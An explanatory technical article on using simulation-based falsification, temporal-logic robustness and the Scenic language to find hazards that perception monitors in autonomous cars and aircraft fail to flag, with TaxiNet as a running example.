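# Simulation-based falsification to find missed hazards of perception monitors

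## Perception monitors and the hazards they miss

A perception monitor is a check that runs alongside the perception system of a car, an aircraft or a robot, and raises an alarm when the machine should no longer trust what that system reports. Monitors have gaps of their own. Simulation-based falsification is a method for finding those gaps: engineers put the vehicle, its perception system and its monitor into a virtual world, and search for situations in which perception fails dangerously and no alarm comes. (Falsification has nothing to do with faking results here. The word means showing a claim to be false, and the claim is that the monitored vehicle always meets some stated safety requirement.)

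### What perception reports and how it goes wrong

An autonomous vehicle's perception system turns sensor data into estimates of where other cars are and how fast they are moving, where the lane runs, and how far the vehicle itself has drifted. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) models it as a network of modules that pass their outputs to one another. In the paper's smallest example, a camera module and a lidar module, which measures distance with laser pulses, each produce a list of obstacles, and a third module fuses the two lists. Planning and control software works from the fused list, so the car will not brake for a pedestrian who isn't on it.

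Ordinary software often fails in ways a simple watchdog can catch, such as a program crashing or a sensor no longer sending data. A neural network, the type of learned program used for much of modern perception, will return an answer in the right format for almost any input. Antonante and colleagues point out that it can produce a wrong prediction without any fault in code or hardware, for instance when the input is unlike its training data. Such a mistake doesn't trigger an error message. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list the ways an object detector's output can be wrong: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, put a real object in the wrong class, or give it the wrong size.

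Many networks attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score is a poor warning of error. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothes. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the network gave one of the digits a probability of at least 0.95. This happens partly because the last step of such a network rescales its scores to add up to one across the ten digits, so it must divide all the probability among digits even when the picture shows a shirt. Missed objects are even harder to catch with confidence scores. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar-based detectors, explains that a missed object may produce no detection at all, and therefore no score.

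Many perception errors do no harm. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an undetected parked car far from the planned path with an undetected pedestrian on it. A perception error is hazardous if it leads to a breach of a safety requirement, or would do so if nothing intervened. The monitor should raise an alarm in time for a fallback, meaning a safer mode such as braking, a simple controller or a human driver. A missed hazard, or miss, is a hazardous perception error for which no alarm comes early enough to act on. A false alarm is an alarm in a run that would have stayed safe without it.

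The words "early enough" matter in that definition because a correct alarm may still be a miss if it comes too late. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car whose perception module processes ten frames a second. At 30 metres a second, roughly motorway speed, the car covers three metres per frame, so it has travelled 30 metres by the time an alarm sounds ten frames after the detector loses a pedestrian. The obvious cure is to react to every perception error, which Chakraborty and colleagues reject as impractical because a car that made an emergency manoeuvre each time would make no progress. Their own monitor, a learned network that scores whether a driving plan is safe given a suspected perception failure, still had a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5% on driving data.

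### Kinds of monitor

A monitor can't compare the perception output with the truth while the car is driving, because the car has no separate source for facts such as a pedestrian's true position. Every monitor instead checks a proxy for correctness, and the choice of proxy determines which errors it misses.

Some monitors cross-check sensors, for instance by comparing the camera's list of obstacles with the lidar's. They cannot detect an error that both sensors share. When the sensors disagree, the monitor cannot tell from the disagreement alone which one is right, and *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a proposal for monitoring automated vehicles, treats this as the core weakness of redundancy. Extra sensors also cost money, and according to TRIM, the expense of carrying them for monitoring alone is not always justified in a production vehicle.

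Other monitors check whether the output is consistent over time and physically plausible. A pedestrian who vanishes between two frames is suspicious, and so is a lorry that jumps sideways. These checks cannot detect an error that is steady and plausible. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) gives an example. A network locates the corners of a runway in a camera image, the system calculates the aircraft's position from them, and the monitor projects the runway back into the image to check whether the corners fit. An error in one corner spoils the fit. But if the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the fit can still be perfect, because the shifted corners look like a normal runway seen from a slightly different place.

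A third approach checks for signs of uncertainty or unfamiliarity. The monitor may use the network's estimate of its own error, or it may compare the input or the network's internal activity with what was typical in training. Checking for unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution detection. Unfamiliarity is only loosely related to error, because a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on an ordinary one.

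Finally, a monitor can check the operating conditions instead of the network. Engineers define an operational design domain (ODD), the range of weather, light, places and speeds the system was built for. The monitor then applies simple rules to check whether the system is within that range, using a clock, a rain sensor or a satellite position. These rules are easy to inspect and certify, but they cannot detect failures inside the permitted range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes grey areas within that range, where the training data did not cover the conditions well enough.

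Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in landing images. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against its intended approach. The second compared simple image statistics, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compared activity inside the network with its activity during correct detections. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of those errors, and all three together caught just under half.

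Together, the three monitors also rejected 31% of all the images even though the network had got them right, which is nearly two in five of its correct answers. Dario and colleagues judge that level of availability too low for safety-critical use. When they corrupted the images, the monitors showed different weaknesses. Under the strongest artificial noise, the image-statistics monitor caught every error, while the internal-activity monitor caught about 6% of them. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the image-statistics monitor missed about 85% of the errors.

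Those figures come from simple monitors that Dario and colleagues chose to illustrate each category. The researchers counted errors in still images, using a strict standard for how closely the network had to outline the runway, and the network's output did not control an aircraft. Some of the errors the monitors missed would have been harmless in a real approach, but the experiment cannot show which. Finding out requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what its sensors pick up next.

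### Why misses are hard to count on the road

A perception monitor logs its alarms, but a missed hazard leaves no entry, so an engineer can recognise the miss only by finding out afterwards what was actually around the vehicle. Usually nobody checks, because most misses end without a crash, for example when another driver swerves or the human driver takes over for some other reason.

Hazards are also rare per kilometre driven. Connected Dependability Cage puts the testing needed to validate an automated driving function, such as motorway driving, at 6.62 billion kilometres. Antonante and colleagues put it in the billions of miles and add that engineers would have to repeat the testing at every software update.

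The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla had added a perception monitor, the "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine incidents.

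The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks this could have led to under-reporting. The case was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) described the monitor's failure as an alleged defect. It also asked Tesla, among other things, which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, a question engineers would want to answer before any crashes happen.

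Engineers can test in simulation whether a monitor misses hazards, because the simulator stores the exact position of each pedestrian it draws. A script can compare the perception output with the truth at every step and record whether an alarm followed. Engineers can simulate thick fog at dawn as often as they like. They can also run the same scene in shadow mode, in which the software records the monitor's alarms but does not act on them, to find out whether the vehicle would have had an accident without the fallback. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, specify that the evaluation may use the true state but the monitor may not, because the true state will not be available to it on the real vehicle. The simulated world is still artificial, and Antonante and colleagues call building a life-like simulator an open problem, in some respects harder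 than self-driving itself.

### A running example: TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, to steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest description. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

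It makes a convenient example because errors and breaches of the requirement are easy to measure. An error is a number of metres or degrees, so nobody has to judge whether a bounding box fits a vehicle. The network is modest by current standards, with 24 layers according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). *GUARDIAN* (2026), a paper on keeping systems safe when an attacker tampers with their perception, still uses a closely related problem as a test case, with camera images of 8 by 16 pixels.

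Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator that rendered the camera images and simulated the aircraft's motion. Boeing had not told the Berkeley members of the team which images it had used for training, so they did not know where the training data had gaps. The team drew more than 4,000 runs at random, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. Because a run could start up to eight metres off the centreline, they relaxed the requirement to give the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and require it to stay there afterwards. The aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When the team replayed the failures with the simulator's true values in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the requirement every time, so every failure was due to hazardous perception errors.

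That version of TaxiNet had no monitor. Torfah and colleagues later added one using the Simplex architecture. In normal conditions, an advanced controller steers by TaxiNet. When conditions look bad, a decision module, which serves as the monitor, switches to a simpler and safer controller, for which they used a stand-in for a human pilot. They suggest basing such a monitor on things like the weather and time of day, rather than the camera image or the network's output, because those are what it is supposed to check. That independence is useful, but a monitor that uses only the time and weather cannot detect skid marks on the runway. Searching the system together with its monitor can reveal such gaps.

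Falsification searches for a counterexample, a concrete test case in which the requirement fails. One counterexample refutes the claim that the system is safe throughout the tested conditions, but a search that finds none does not show that none exists. Proof can establish that no counterexample exists, but only for a mathematical model of the system that is simple enough to analyse. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), for example, reduces TaxiNet's output to five bands of cross-track error and three of heading error. Torfah and colleagues consider full correctness unrealistic for monitors, because it would take an exhaustive search through the joint behaviour of the system and its environment. Statistical estimation measures how often failures happen, and needs test cases in the proportions in which they occur in the world. The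 55.2% above is an estimate only for the mixture of conditions that Fremont and colleagues specified, in which starting headings up to 30 degrees askew are as likely as straight ones. If a search steers towards failures, as the better ones do, the share of failing runs no longer estimates the failure rate even for that mixture, because it also depends on how good the search is at finding failures.

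Engineers look for missed hazards in a repeated cycle. They first define a miss precisely enough for a program to score each run. They then describe the conditions to test, often in a specialized language such as Scenic, and simulate the vehicle in those conditions with the monitor attached. A search tool, such as the VerifAI toolkit that Fremont and colleagues used, picks each new test case, in many set-ups using the results of earlier ones. The engineers confirm that the misses it finds could happen to a real vehicle, repair the monitor, and report what they searched and what they left out. They then search again, because the repaired monitor may have new gaps.

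## Defining a missed hazard so that a search can find it

A search tool needs a number for each simulated run that falls as the run gets closer to a miss, where perception fails and nobody gets a warning. To compute it, engineers write the requirement that every perception failure triggers a warning as a formula in temporal logic, then measure how far each run is from violating that formula.

### Temporal logic and robustness

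Temporal logic is ordinary logic with operators for time, chiefly "always" and "eventually". For vehicles, engineers use metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, which also allow time limits. Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet becomes "always, the cross-track error is at most 1.5 metres". For runs that start off the centreline, Fremont and colleagues put "always" inside "eventually", so the requirement becomes "eventually, within 10 seconds, the error is always at most 1.5 metres".

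Such a formula is either true or false of a run, which gives a search little guidance. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses the example of a car whose speed must stay below 120 for 30 seconds. A run that peaks at 60 and a run that peaks at 119 both pass, although a little more throttle would make the faster one fail. Robustness is the smallest value of the limit minus the speed over the whole run, so these two runs get 60 and 1, and a run that reaches 130 gets −10. The sign shows whether the run meets the requirement, and the size shows by how much it passes or fails.

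Larger formulas follow a few rules:

- "Not A" has the robustness of A with its sign flipped.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, since both parts must hold.
- "A or B" has the larger, since one part is enough.
- "Always A" has the smallest value of A over the time in question, and "eventually A" has the largest.

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's. According to Zhang and colleagues, most requirements in industry have this form, with a trigger that must always lead to a countermeasure. For a perception monitor, the trigger is a hazardous perception error and the countermeasure is an alarm.

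### A formula for a miss

The full requirement is: always, if the run is hazardous now, the monitor raised an alarm between *w* and *L* seconds ago.

*L* is the time the fallback needs to work, so an alarm more recent than that is too late. *w* limits how old an alarm can be. Without it, a monitor would get credit for an unrelated alarm a minute earlier.

To say how hazardous a run is at time *t*, an engineer takes two margins. One is how far the vehicle is beyond its safety limit, and the other is how far the perception error is beyond what the engineer allows. Both have to be positive for the run to count as hazardous, so the combined margin *m*(*t*) is the smaller of the two. The monitor produces a score *s*(*t*) and raises an alarm when the score goes above a threshold τ. "The monitor raised an alarm at some moment in the window" is an "eventually" statement, so its robustness is the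 largest value of *s* − τ in the window. Putting this into the "if, then" rule, and taking the smallest value over the run for "always", gives

$$\rho = \min_{t}\ \max\Big(-m(t),\ \max_{t' \in [t-w,\ t-L]} \big(s(t')-\tau\big)\Big)$$

A negative ρ indicates a miss, meaning that at some moment the run was hazardous and every score in the window was below the threshold.

Torfah and colleagues used a limit of 2.5 metres from the centreline when they built a monitor for TaxiNet. Suppose the engineer also allows the network an error of 1 metre (a figure picked for this example). At some moment in a run, the aircraft is 3 metres off the centreline and the network's estimate is wrong by 2.5 metres. These exceed the limits by 0.5 and 1.5 metres, so *m* is 0.5. The highest monitor score in the window is 0.35 against a threshold of 0.5, so the alarm term is −0.15. The larger of −0.5 and −0.15 is −0.15,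 which is negative, so this is a miss. If the highest score had been 0.6, the alarm term and the result would both have been +0.1, and that moment would have passed. The run passes only if every moment passes.

The formula needs three adjustments before it works on real runs. An aircraft that starts off the centreline may be in breach at time zero, before any monitor could have raised an alarm, so the formula should apply only after the ten seconds that the requirement allows for getting back. During a long breach, the window moves with *t*, so a timely alarm raised before the aircraft crossed the limit will have dropped out of the window ten seconds later. It's simplest to judge each breach at the moment it begins, because on a real aircraft the fallback would be in control from then on. Finally, the error that pushed the aircraft off course may be over by the time it crosses the limit,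 so the formula should use the largest perception error of the previous few seconds instead of the current one.

### When the number misleads the search

The formula in the worked example compares −0.5, which is in metres, with −0.15, which is on the scale of a score between 0 and 1, as if they had the same units. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm term always lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so an aircraft 3 metres off the centreline and one 30 metres off can both come out at −0.15. In safe cases, the terms in metres dominate, and the monitor's score can't affect the result until the aircraft is more than 2 metres off the centreline and the estimate is wrong by more than half a metre.

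Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin runs into the thousands and the speed margin into the tens, so the speed rarely affects the search. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would widen this gap, even though the car would behave the same.

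The usual fix is to divide each margin by a typical size. In the TaxiNet example, dividing by the limits gives 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 for the breach, 1.5/1 = 1.5 for the perception error and −0.15/0.5 = −0.3 for the alarm. The result is now −0.2, and it depends on the distance from the centreline again. With the score of 0.6, the result is +0.2. Scaling changes the slope that the search follows, but it can't turn a miss into a pass, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

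Scaling can still mislead if it uses one range for every quantity. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a requirement on speed and engine revolutions where the robustness is 45. Dividing by 2,100, the top of the range that covers both quantities, gives about 0.02, which looks like a run close to failure. But the 45 is a margin of speed, and it is large for a speed. The paper instead calculates the range from the part of the formula that determines the robustness value. Zhang and colleagues go further and avoid mixing the quantities at all. At each step, their algorithm picks one part of the formula and tries to violate it.

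A yes/no alarm is harder to repair. If the monitor outputs only 0 or 1, the alarm term is either −0.5 or +0.5. When a search finds a hazardous run with an alarm, this term doesn't show which change to the scene would bring the monitor closer to not raising one. The decision-tree monitor that Torfah and colleagues trained for TaxiNet is of this kind. Engineers who can inspect the monitor's internals can often recover a number, such as how far the rain reading is from the value at which a rule fires. If they can't, the search has to look for hazardous runs and check afterwards whether the monitor raised an alarm.

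Late alarms raise a similar problem. Suppose the breach begins at 20 seconds and the fallback needs 3, so the alarm must come by 17. A yes/no monitor that fires at 17.1 seconds gets the same −0.5 as one that never fires, because the formula measures signal values, not timing. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) calls this kind of measure "space" robustness, as opposed to "time" robustness. A car that must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds and peaks at 100 gets a space robustness of 20, no matter when in those 10 seconds it peaks. To measure lateness, an engineer can score the monitor as 17 minus the time of the alarm. The alarm at 17.1 seconds then gets −0.1, and a search can look for scenarios where the alarm comes even later.

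### Large errors that do nothing and small errors that cause crashes

The breach margin complicates the formula, but without it the search would look only for large perception errors with no alarm. It would find many of these, most of them useless.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) identify which errors matter by inserting an imaginary object at some place in the scene and checking whether the planner, the software that decides what the car does, would change its action. For a simple braking planner, the places where it would are a corridor in front of the car. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, there are no such places. To save computing power, they run a low-resolution detector over the whole image, then a better one only on those places and on the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, this gave the same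 action as full high-resolution processing on about 98% of frames while using about a quarter of the pixels, so the low-resolution detector's errors in the rest of the image rarely affected the planner's action.

*Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, treats the two margins separately. They tested an off-the-shelf driving agent on a motorway in the CARLA driving simulator and wrote separate requirements for the parts of the system and for the whole. The requirements include that the estimated positions of other cars must be within a set bound of 2 metres, that the controller must brake whenever the estimated gap to the car in front is no more than the braking distance plus a safety allowance, and that the car must not crash. When a run breaks the perception requirement without a crash, they consider that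 perception may be faulty and the car avoided a crash by luck, that the 2-metre bound may be too strict, or that a constant in the model may be wrong. When the car crashes even though every component met its requirement, something in the requirements or the model is wrong. An engineer who picks 1 metre for TaxiNet should expect to do the same kind of tuning.

The tuning is delicate because small errors can be dangerous. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the self-driving company Five AI searched for perception errors that score well on standard measures but still make a car crash. They tested two planners in five urban and motorway scenes in CARLA. A script replaced the detector. It took the true positions of the other cars and shifted a car, rotated it or deleted it from a frame before the data reached the planner. The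 researchers had first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scene caused no collision.

Their search first hid one car at a time for the whole run to find which cars the planner would hit if it received no detections of them. It then shortened the time a car was hidden until it found roughly the shortest disappearance that still caused a collision. Finally, it made random changes, restoring detections and adding small shifts in position and angle. It kept a change only if the perception score went up and there was still a collision.

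Sadeghi and colleagues used the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure that combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it places them, and a variant that penalises the longest gap. In most of the crashes they found, the detections scored above the 99th percentile of what a strong real detector achieves on real driving data. In the left-turn scene, the planner crashed after the script had deleted one detection and kept 383, with an average position error of 12 centimetres. In an overtaking scene, it took two deletions and an average error of 21 centimetres. Causing a crash was hardest when the planner was following a car in its lane, which took 63 deletions and an average error of 55 centimetres.

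A statistical model of the detector's errors rated the crash sequences as fairly likely. But when Sadeghi and colleagues disturbed the sequences at random, the crashes quickly disappeared, so each crash depends on a narrow range of errors. They say they can't estimate the total probability of such sequences or show that it is small. They also injected the errors by hand, so the study doesn't show that any camera image would make a detector produce them. It does show that a good average score is no evidence that an error sequence is harmless, because the harm depends on when the errors occur and which car they concern.

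The allowance for perception error in the miss formula should therefore be low. A flat allowance of 1 metre would probably pass nearly every frame of the left-turn crash, and the search would discard the run as not a perception problem. A low allowance lets in some runs where the controller was to blame, but engineers can remove those afterwards by replaying each run on the simulator's true values, as Fremont and colleagues did.

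### Requirements about lists of objects

TaxiNet's perception error is the difference between its estimate and the true value. A car's object detector returns a list of objects whose length can change from frame to frame, so its error cannot be computed by a single subtraction. Signal temporal logic can track a fixed number of objects by giving each its own signals, but it cannot express that every object in this frame was also in the previous one.

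*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitoring tool built on two logics. Timed quality temporal logic adds "for every object" and "there is an object", along with each object's identity, class and confidence, and a way to refer back to an earlier frame. Spatio-temporal quality logic adds the geometry of the boxes a detector draws around objects, such as their areas and overlaps. One formula requires consistent detections. If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and is well inside the picture, the same object must have been in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Another formula requires smooth movement, meaning that an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

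Balakrishnan and colleagues attached the tool to a detector and a tracker in CARLA. They staged a cyclist crossing a badly lit road after sunset and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They report how long a check took, which was about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and around half a millisecond with ten. The work grows steeply with the number of objects that a formula compares, but half a millisecond is still fast enough for a car.

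These formulas are the monitor itself. In them, "for every object" ranges only over the objects in the detector's output, so if the detector never reports a pedestrian, both formulas hold and the monitor raises no alarm. A search for misses would look for runs that satisfy PerceMon's formulas but still end in a breach. For the perception margin in *m*(*t*), engineers can write formulas in the same logics that range over the simulator's true list of pedestrians and cars. PerceMon also gives a graded value for each formula, so it doesn't have the yes/no problem.

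### Shadow runs and active reruns

The miss formula assumes that the alarm doesn't affect the flight. If the fallback takes over as soon as the monitor fires, the aircraft moves differently, the camera takes different pictures, and the predicted breach may never happen. Engineers then can't know whether it would have happened without the fallback. So they first run each test in shadow mode, with the fallback off, and compute ρ from that run. They then repeat the test with the fallback on.

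The rerun has to start from the same random seed, the number that fixes all the simulator's random choices, so that the traffic and weather are the same up to the first alarm. A seed isn't always enough, because some simulators give slightly different results each time even with the same seed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) check for this in *RESCUE*, a study of monitors for robot arms. Before they trust a comparison, they save the complete state of the simulator and the robot's software, restore it with all random disturbances switched off, and require the run to continue exactly as before.

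The pair of runs gives a verdict that neither run could give alone:

| Shadow run | Alarm | Active run | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | None | Same as shadow run | Miss |
| Breach | Too late | Breach or safe | Miss, but *L* may be too long if the active run is safe |
| Breach | In time | Safe | Caught |
| Breach | In time | Breach | The monitor worked and the fallback failed |
| Safe | Any | Safe | False alarm |
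| Safe | Any | Breach | False alarm that caused harm |

Engineers can skip the rerun when the monitor never fired, since the fallback would have had nothing to respond to.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends this kind of comparison because it measures both the safety a monitor adds and the availability it takes away. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) provides the standard names for these quantities. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor. Dario and colleagues report these same measures for runway images, counted one image at a time. Counting whole runs instead brings in the last row of the table, which a still image can't show.

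The paired runs can also correct *L*, which so far is only an estimate of how long the fallback takes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restart failed robot runs from many saved moments to find the latest one from which the robot could still succeed. That moment depends heavily on the fallback. In one set of 66 failures, 14 had a moment from which carrying on would have given at least an even chance of success, by a cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery that freezes the arm, lets go of anything it is holding and backs off. In other test conditions, the same script made success less likely. Changing a monitor's fallback may therefore change which hazards count as missed.

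They also calculated the false alarm rate at which a monitor breaks even, which is the odds of failure, times the loss avoided by catching a failure, divided by the loss from a needless stop. For their robots, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even with false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded. The rate is low because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, and stopping it early saves only the rest of the attempt. An aircraft leaving a runway is a much greater loss, so the same formula could justify more false alarms from its monitor.

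### How published work labels a hazard

Few published studies use the full formula above. Most label each moment of a run by a simpler rule, and the choice of rule affects what counts as a miss.

The most common definition of a hazard is a collision within a fixed time. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), a system that retrains a monitor on its own mistakes, labels a frame 1 if the car will collide within the next *H* seconds and 0 if not. In the miss formula, this means *w* = *H* and *L* = 0. An alarm a tenth of a second before impact counts as correct, although it comes too late to brake, and an alarm slightly more than *H* seconds before impact counts as false. The paper does report warning times separately. The label also covers collisions from any cause, including bad planning when perception was perfect.

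*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) labels a planned path by whether it would hit another road user at any point over the planning horizon. In closed-loop tests, letting the resulting monitor's alarms trigger the brakes cut the collision rate of a driving system called UniAD from 63.9% to 23.7%. Those test scenes were all dangerous, so they reveal little about needless stops. On recorded driving, at a threshold that caught half of the collisions, between 37% and 54% of the alarms were false, depending on the planner.

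Other work labels the perception errors themselves, for instance by counting consecutive missed detections. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, fills in short gaps, so only long ones should matter, but it is hard to choose how long. In the experiments of Sadeghi and colleagues, the shortest disappearance that caused a crash ranged from 48 missed detections in the left turn to 172 in lane following, and when small position errors were added, a single missed detection was enough. Torfah and colleagues labelled the consequences instead. They skipped five time steps ahead, to leave time for a response, and labelled a moment as good if the aircraft met its requirement in at least eight of the next ten steps. This label ignores brief excursions and includes something like *L*.

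Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, label every wrong perception output as an error and treat hazards separately. Their monitor learns which conditions, such as weather or time of day, are associated with errors. They then look for the conditions in which errors lead to hazards at an acceptably low rate.

Predicted risk measures hazard by degree, which avoids a yes-or-no definition. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, define risk as the probability that the system will break its requirement within the next *h* steps, given everything that has actually happened so far. The monitor has only the sensor readings, so the best it can do is average the risk over all the histories that fit those readings. It raises an alarm when this average passes a threshold. Because risk is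 graded, it gives a search the direction it needs, but calculating it requires a probabilistic model of the traffic and the sensors, which Skurka and colleagues have to learn from simulated runs.

Risk also makes false alarms harder to judge. Suppose the monitor fired, but the aircraft stays within its limit in the shadow run. By the table above, that's a false alarm. But if engineers restart the run from the moment of the alarm 20 times with slightly different wind, and the aircraft breaches the limit in 6 of those runs, the alarm was probably worth raising.

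## Describing the test conditions in Scenic

The miss formula can score any run, but someone has to specify which runs are possible. Scenic, a programming language developed mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, is designed for this. An engineer writes a short program that describes a kind of situation, such as a badly parked car somewhere along a road. Each execution of the program produces a different concrete case, such as a car half a metre from the kerb at an angle of 14 degrees. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) introduced the language for still scenes on flat ground. A longer paper with nearly the same title, *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), added movement over time, and *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) added the third dimension.

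The properties that a program varies are called semantic features. The published program for TaxiNet has six, including the time of day and the aircraft's heading. Searching over six features is far easier than searching over every pixel of a camera image. Torfah and colleagues also point out that any counterexample has a meaning, such as "rain at four in the afternoon", whereas a search over pixels tends to return noise.

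A Scenic program also gives each situation a probability, which is needed to estimate the failure rate but not to search for failures. For example, *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a Scenic program as the distribution of environments when calculating bounds on the chance of failure.

### Objects, positions and requirements

This program describes a badly parked car. It uses Scenic's driving library, and the lines that name the map and the simulator would come before it.

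```
ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing Range(10, 20) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to spot) < 30
```

`ego` is the vehicle under test, and the scene is rendered from its point of view. The program doesn't give it a position, so Scenic uses the default for cars and places it at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The road and the kerb are both regions, meaning sets of points where an object can be. The second line picks a random point on the part of the kerb that the ego car can see.

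The third line puts the parked car's right-hand side half a metre from that point. The car's position therefore depends on its width, which varies with its randomly chosen model. In an ordinary programming language, the engineer would have to pick a random model first and then calculate the position from it. Scenic works out the order automatically. The fourth line turns the car by an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, with all angles equally likely. Scenic also supports normal distributions and weighted choices.

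The last line is a hard requirement, so Scenic discards any scene in which the point is 30 metres away or more. By default, Scenic also requires that objects do not overlap and that they stay inside the workspace. An engineer can also write a probabilistic requirement. With `require[0.5]`, Scenic enforces the condition on only half of the scenes, so the condition holds at least half of the time, and more often if some of the other scenes meet it by chance.

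### Behaviour over time

Objects in Scenic can move and react. A behaviour is a function that picks an action for its object at each time step, such as a throttle setting. Scenic sends all the actions to the simulator, which moves the world forward by one step and sends back the new positions. A pedestrian can therefore wait until the ego car is within 15 metres and then start crossing. A behaviour can also have interrupts, which suspend it while some condition holds. For example, a car following its lane can brake for an obstacle and then carry on.

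A behaviour may draw random numbers while it runs, for example to vary the braking force slightly at every step. The search tool doesn't choose these numbers, which is another reason to fix the random seed when comparing a shadow run with an active one.

In Scenic, a monitor is a function that runs alongside the simulation and checks or records something. It is unrelated to a perception monitor, but it is a convenient place to attach one. *Falsification of Driving Systems*, the manual for the ScenicRules driving benchmark, explains how to wrap a driving system in a small Python class that returns throttle, brake and steering at each step, and uses a Scenic monitor to pass it the car's current speed. The same arrangement could pass data to a perception monitor and log its alarms, which is all that shadow mode requires.

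Engineers can also write scenarios as modules, which can run at the same time, run one after another, or be chosen at random with weights. Each module can have preconditions. For example, a module in which a car runs a red light needs an intersection, so Scenic leaves it out of the random choice when there isn't one. Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, describe using modules to test the open-source driving system Apollo on a longer drive. When Apollo reaches an intersection, the program creates the other road users for an intersection scenario, then removes them once Apollo has passed. Long drives like this are useful for testing monitors that check consistency over time, because the output of such a monitor depends on what happened earlier.

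### Three dimensions and what the camera can see

Scenic 2 treated the world as flat and objects as boxes. A scene could not start with a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because their overlapping boxes counted as a collision. Scenic 3 uses the objects' real shapes and gives each object a pitch and a roll as well as a heading. Pitch and roll are necessary for describing a landing aircraft, though mostly not for a taxiing one.

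For perception monitors, the more important change is visibility. Scenic 2 checked whether the corners of an object's box were within the camera's field of view and ignored anything in between, so it could label a car behind a building as visible. Scenic 3 traces rays from the camera to the object. In their example, Vin and colleagues place buildings beside an intersection and require that the ego car cannot see a crossing car until it is less than 75 metres away:

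```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

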